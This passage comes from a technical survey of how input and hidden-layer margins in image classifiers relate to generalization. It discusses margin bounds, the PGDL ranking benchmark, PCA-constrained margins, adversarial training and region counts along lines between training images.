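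A generalization bound needs a lower bound on the margin, because cells based on an overestimate may be too wide. Even overestimating γ by 4.65 percent makes the number of cells K too small by a factor of about 1.8 at intrinsic dimension k = 13 and 3.3 at k = 26, the range that Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10. The strict version of the theorem also depends on the smallest margin, and an attack that estimates margins accurately on average can be far off on one sample. Underestimates are safe, but they require more cells and so loosen the bound.

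With pseudo-robustness, samples that are neither certified nor successfully attacked have to count as exceptions. Suppose that 90 percent of the training samples are certified at radius γ, attacks succeed on 4 percent, and the remaining 6 percent are undecided. The valid penalty is then 10 percentage points, although the true share of exceptions may be only 4 percent. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls the share of undecided samples among those classified correctly the certification gap.

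The theorem's margin is defined only over possible inputs, so it is at least as large as the ordinary margin. A certificate still gives a valid lower bound because it covers every point in the ball. An attack may no longer give an upper bound, because the image it finds might not be a possible input.

Whether a margin estimate is too large or too small matters much less when comparing networks, because an estimate that is always 5 percent too large ranks them in the same order as the exact margin.

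### Margins at hidden layers

In an early large comparison, *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) trained 216 convolutional networks and 216 residual networks on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They varied width, regularization and other settings, so that the gap between training and test accuracy ranged from 1 to 35 percentage points for the convolutional networks and from 1 to 75 points on CIFAR-100.

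The study measured margins at the input and at three hidden layers. A hidden-layer margin is how far that layer's values would have to move to change the prediction. The study estimated this distance by dividing the difference between the two relevant class scores by the length of that difference's gradient. The estimate is exact if the scores are linear, but can otherwise be too large or too small. To remove the effect of rescaling the weights, the study divided each margin by a measure of how much the layer's values vary across the training set.

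Jiang and colleagues summarized the margins at each of four layers with five statistics, such as the median and the quartiles. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers. The table shows the adjusted R², which is roughly the share of the variation in the gap that the formula explains, adjusted for the number of variables.

| Measure | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
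|---|---|---|---|
| Margins at four layers | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Margins at four layers, not normalized | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Margins at the best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Output margins divided by spectral complexity | 0.73 | not computed | not computed |
| Input margins estimated from the Jacobian | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The last row uses a margin estimate from Sokolić and colleagues. On networks left out of the fit, it always did worse than guessing the average gap, while the margins at four layers reached an R² of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96. This test is easier than it looks because Jiang and colleagues trained every configuration two or three times. With ordinary random splits, most of the networks left out had the same settings as a network used for the fit.

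In one comparison of two convolutional networks, the one with 85.1 percent test accuracy had larger hidden-layer margins than the one with 55.2 percent, but its input margins were slightly smaller, contrary to the expectation that margins increase with test accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues also found that summaries of the whole distribution worked well, and they described the smallest margin as brittle and sensitive to outliers. *Improving Generalization of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Margin Distribution* (Lyu, Wang and Zhou, 2018) derives a bound with a similar motivation. The bound contains the factor (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), where λ is the standard deviation of the output margins divided by their mean. The factor is 1 if all margins are equal and 3 if λ = 0.5, and multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change it. To compare the bound with the measured gap during training, Lyu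 and colleagues rescaled it to the same range. Their plot therefore tests whether the two curves have a similar shape, but not whether the bound's value is close to the gap.

A quantity can correlate well with the generalization gap without being a good bound on it. For example, 50 times the gap correlates perfectly with the gap but would usually be too large to be a useful guarantee. A bound of 40 percentage points for every network could be valid and informative even though it wouldn't correlate with the gap. The formula of Jiang and colleagues gives no guarantee, and fitting it requires the test accuracy of many similar networks.

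### A benchmark for ranking networks

*Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (PGDL) was a competition at NeurIPS 2020, and its 550 trained image classifiers later became a public benchmark. They are divided into eight tasks, and the networks within a task were trained on the same images with different settings. Competitors had to rank them by generalization gap using only their weights and training data. All the networks had a training loss close to zero, so ranking them by gap is nearly the same as ranking them by test accuracy. This was not true of the 2018 study, where some networks had a small gap only because strong regularization had lowered their training accuracy.

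Kendall's rank correlation scores a ranking by the share of pairs of networks in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it runs from −1 to 1. Mouton explains that a measure that responds only to the learning rate can score well if the learning rate causes much of the variation in the generalization gap, even if the measure ranks networks at random in every other respect. One remedy is to compare only networks that differ in a single setting and then average over the settings.

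The competition used a stricter score, conditional mutual information. It is how much knowing which of two networks has the higher measure tells you about which has the larger gap, among networks that share two chosen settings. The final score is the lowest value over all choices of two settings, on a scale from 0 to 100. It is harder to interpret than a rank correlation, and it ignores direction, so a measure that ranked every pair backwards would also score 100.

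### Searching along the main directions of variation

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, found that ordinary input margins do a poor job of ranking these networks by generalization. They suspected that the nearest point with a different prediction often lies in a direction irrelevant to real images. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image, so a boundary reached only by brightening them has no effect on how real digits are classified.

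They therefore restricted the search to the directions in which the training images vary most. Principal component analysis finds these directions. The first component is the direction with the largest variance, the second has the largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. A standard rule for finding the point where the variance levels off selected between three and eight components per dataset. With these components as the rows of a matrix P, the constrained margin between the correct class i and another class j is approximately

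(fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖P(∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x))‖.

The formula uses only the part of the gradient that lies along the chosen directions. The algorithm takes a small step toward the class with the smallest estimated distance, recalculates, and repeats until the distance settles. After every step, it moves any out-of-range pixel values back into the range of the data. Each network's score is the average constrained margin over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images.

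The table gives Kendall's correlation between the average margin and test accuracy. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10, and the two CINIC-10 tasks use networks with and without batch normalization.

| Data | Constrained margin | Ordinary input margin | First hidden layer | All hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
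| CINIC-10, batch-normalized | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| CINIC-10, not normalized | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

If there are no ties, an average of 0.66 means about 83 percent of pairs are in the right order, compared with 62 percent for ordinary input margins. On the competition's own score, which has a maximum of 100, constrained margins averaged 27.0 over its four held-out tasks. The winning team's best method, which combines the clustering of hidden-layer values with accuracy on blended training images, scored 22.9, and the best later method in the comparison scored 23.6.

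Mouton and colleagues also repeated the search with later components, ten at a time. On the first CIFAR-10 task, the correlation fell steadily and became negative. The average distance to the boundary dropped sharply after the first few groups, so the nearest boundaries tend to lie in directions of moderate variance, roughly components 100 to 1,000. When they instead kept adding directions, the result approached that of the ordinary input margin.

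On several tasks, the relationship between constrained margin and accuracy varies with network depth, so a deep and a shallow network with the same constrained margin can differ in accuracy. On the CINIC-10 task without batch normalization, the correlation improved with more components but never exceeded 0.4. However, no network in the plots by Mouton and colleagues combines a large constrained margin with poor accuracy, or a small one with high accuracy. They suggest that a larger constrained margin may always help, even where it does not fully determine how networks rank in accuracy.

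### Is this the margin in the theorem?

The theorem counts only possible inputs. Restricting the search to a handful of principal components only roughly approximates this, because the components are a crude model of the possible images. The constrained margin can therefore be too small or too large. It can be too small because adding a multiple of a component to a photograph can produce an image that no camera would take.

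The constrained margin can also be far too large. Suppose the inputs fill a rectangle 10 units long and 1 unit high, and the class depends only on the height. The first principal component runs along the length, so a search in that direction never reaches the boundary. The constrained margin is therefore infinite, even though some possible inputs lie just across the boundary from a training sample.

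Mouton and colleagues describe their restriction as a new distance on the input space, but leave open what such a distance should satisfy. The theorem constrains the choice, because the margin and the covering number must use the same distance. For CIFAR-10, the search uses five of 3,072 directions. If images count as close only when they differ in those five directions alone, the constrained margin is the right margin. But two images can then share a cell only if they agree exactly in the other 3,067 directions, so practically every image needs its own cell and the bound is vacuous.

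One could instead ignore those 3,067 directions when measuring distance. Covering the remaining five dimensions takes comparatively few cells, but the margin must then allow for every way that possible images can vary in the ignored directions, so it may be close to zero. The cells can be few and the margin large only if the classifier's predictions barely depend on the ignored directions, as with the earlier classifier that used only one of ten features. The nearby boundaries in components 100 to 1,000 suggest that trained networks are not like this. So although the constrained margin is a good predictor on this benchmark, inserting it into the theorem would not give a valid bound.

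### Noisy training samples

An average margin also depends on the kind of noise in the training data. Mouton trained networks of various sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after corrupting some of the samples by changing their labels or applying Gaussian noise to the images. Samples with wrong labels had very small margins, as expected from the limit from class separation, because a mislabelled image lies among correctly labelled images of its true class.

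Noise in the images had a different effect. The corrupted images had smaller margins than their clean counterparts, and even the clean images in the same training set had smaller margins than in networks trained only on clean data. Two networks can therefore differ in average margin because their training sets contain different kinds of noise. Mouton also found that large margins at the input or hidden layers did not correlate strongly with test performance in many cases.

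Margins can also be compared between inputs to a single network. *RAT* (2025) uses an input's margin to measure confidence, assuming that predictions close to the boundary are more likely to be wrong. It reports that this detects misclassified inputs better than other common confidence measures on many benchmarks. This helps to decide which of a network's predictions to trust, but a network with larger margins overall is not necessarily more accurate than another.

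### Adversarial training: a smaller gap in loss, more errors

All these comparisons are between networks whose margins happened to differ, whereas adversarial training tries to enlarge the margins directly. Wen and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, using training images altered to raise the loss as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than a set limit of 4, 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. They did not measure input margins, but training with a higher limit should produce larger ones.

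As the changes grew, the gap between training and test loss shrank on all three datasets, while the test error rose. The output margins clustered around zero, so the networks were less confident and more test images fell just on the wrong side of the boundary. The gap between training and test error also shrank on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but it grew on CIFAR-10.

A made-up two-class example shows how the gap in loss can shrink while the gap in error grows. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class.

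| | Confident network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class when right / when wrong | 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| Training error | 0% | 5% |
| Test error | 10% | 20% |
| Training loss | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Test loss | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Gap in loss | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Gap in error | 10 points | 15 points |

The cautious network makes twice as many mistakes, but it has a smaller gap in loss and even a lower test loss because each mistake adds less to the loss. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where many training images were only just on the correct side of the boundary. They consider the gap in loss the better measure of generalization because it reflects confidence. The error rate matters more to someone who uses only the predicted class. When Wen and colleagues also limited the spectral norms of the layers strongly enough, the gap in error on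 CIFAR-10 shrank too.

Even a smaller gap between training and test error does not guarantee a smaller test error, as the classifier that labels every image "cat" showed. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the test error rose while the gap shrank, so the training error must have risen by more than the gap shrank.

Measurements by Yang and colleagues imply that a classifier can fit every CIFAR-10 training label with a margin of 0.106. This is larger than a change of 16 on the 255-point scale, which equals 0.063 on the scale they use. The classes are therefore far enough apart for the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 to be avoidable, but adversarial training did not produce such a classifier that is also accurate on new images.

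These results do not contradict the margin bounds. Wen and colleagues point out that networks with smaller output margins had smaller gaps between training and test loss, although their bound might suggest the reverse. The bound is only an upper limit on the gap, so the gap can shrink while the bound grows.

### Whether training favours large input margins

If ordinary training produced large input margins by itself, that could help explain why networks generalize, but a related theoretical result does not establish that it does. The result covers a common type of ReLU network, in which scaling all the weights scales the output by a fixed power of the scaling factor. For these networks, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) approaches a solution of a maximum-margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every training sample an output margin of at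 least 1. The theorem only guarantees a stationary point, which may not be the best solution. More importantly, the problem concerns output margins relative to the size of the weights, and these margins can be large even when input margins are small.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that a trained network can have a small test error without being robust to small perturbations. Their data form clusters in d dimensions, with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d. If there are somewhat more training samples than clusters, and training reaches a low enough loss, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network leads to a small test error. Yet a single perturbation much smaller than √d changes the predictions of different trained networks on different inputs. Another two-layer network exists that classifies the data correctly and resists perturbations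 of order √d.

A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the centres are exactly at right angles, and let the weight vector be the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. The score at each centre then has size d, and the weight vector has length √(kd), so each centre is √(d/k) from the boundary. For d = 10,000 and k = 100, this distance is 10, whereas assigning each input to the nearest centre would give a margin of about 71. The linear classifier's margin is smaller because its score depends on all 100 centres, so small changes along each of their directions can add up to a large change in the score.

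Even when training converges to the largest input margin, it can take very long. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two ReLU units and two training samples, at −1 and +1. The best boundary is at 0, which gives a margin of 1. Gradient descent moves the boundary toward 0, but its position after t steps is roughly c/ln t, where c depends on the starting weights. The position is a ratio whose numerator approaches a constant while the weights in its denominator grow only logarithmically. Halving the distance to 0 therefore requires squaring the number of steps. With c = 1, the boundary is at about 0.14 after 1,000 steps and 0.07 after a million.

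Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and expect larger networks to be no faster. But in this example, the margin has already reached 0.86 after 1,000 steps, so a margin can be large even if it converges slowly to the maximum. On real images, ordinary training can produce an accurate classifier with margins far below the largest possible, as it did for the standard CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues, described earlier. The average margin can still grow with width and training time, as in the experiments of von Berg and colleagues.

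### Counting regions instead of measuring distances

Input margins are hard to compute, so Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the decision boundary differently in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*. They drew a straight line between two random training images and counted the segments on which the predicted class stays the same. For example, a line along which the prediction changes from "cat" to "dog" to "truck" has three segments. Rescaling the weights changes neither this count nor the input margin.

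Networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and strengths of weight decay. The average count had a correlation with the generalization gap of 0.98 for each of three architectures and 0.93 for all three together. Across nine architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. Output margins and the distance of the weights from their starting values correlated only weakly with the gap on CIFAR-10. The relation between count and gap appeared only during training. For one residual network, the correlation was −0.53 after 20 passes through the data and 0.98 after 100.

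Higher learning rates and smaller batches gave fewer regions. Li and colleagues partly explain the effect of the learning rate for two-layer ReLU networks trained with a squared loss. The number of regions on a line is at most the number of active units at its two ends, plus 2. Many active units make the loss curve sharply as the weights change, but gradient descent tends to settle where this curvature is about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The average count is therefore at most of order n/(r²η), where n is the number of training samples and r is a lower bound on the length of the inputs. The bound on the count grows with n, whereas the residual network's measured counts stayed close to three, so the theorem supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

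A small number of regions along the line between two training images does not imply a large margin. If the prediction changes once along the line, there are two regions whether the change is halfway along or right next to a training image. The line also passes through blends of two photographs, which are not possible inputs. Li and colleagues' results are good evidence that networks with simpler boundaries between training images generalize better, but they do not show that training keeps the boundary away from those images.

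Burfitt and colleagues measured something closer to the quantity that pseudo-robustness requires. They sampled points near the training data and estimated the share of those points within a small distance of the decision boundary. If the distance is small enough, this share is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface area in that region. They compared networks trained with different amounts of dropout on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks with less boundary near the data were more accurate, but the relation was less stable for fully connected networks. Their estimates can be too low because they used the fast gradient sign method, which can miss a nearby boundary. Pseudo-robustness would require an upper limit on the share of training samples near the boundary, at a distance large enough to keep the number of cells well below the number of samples.
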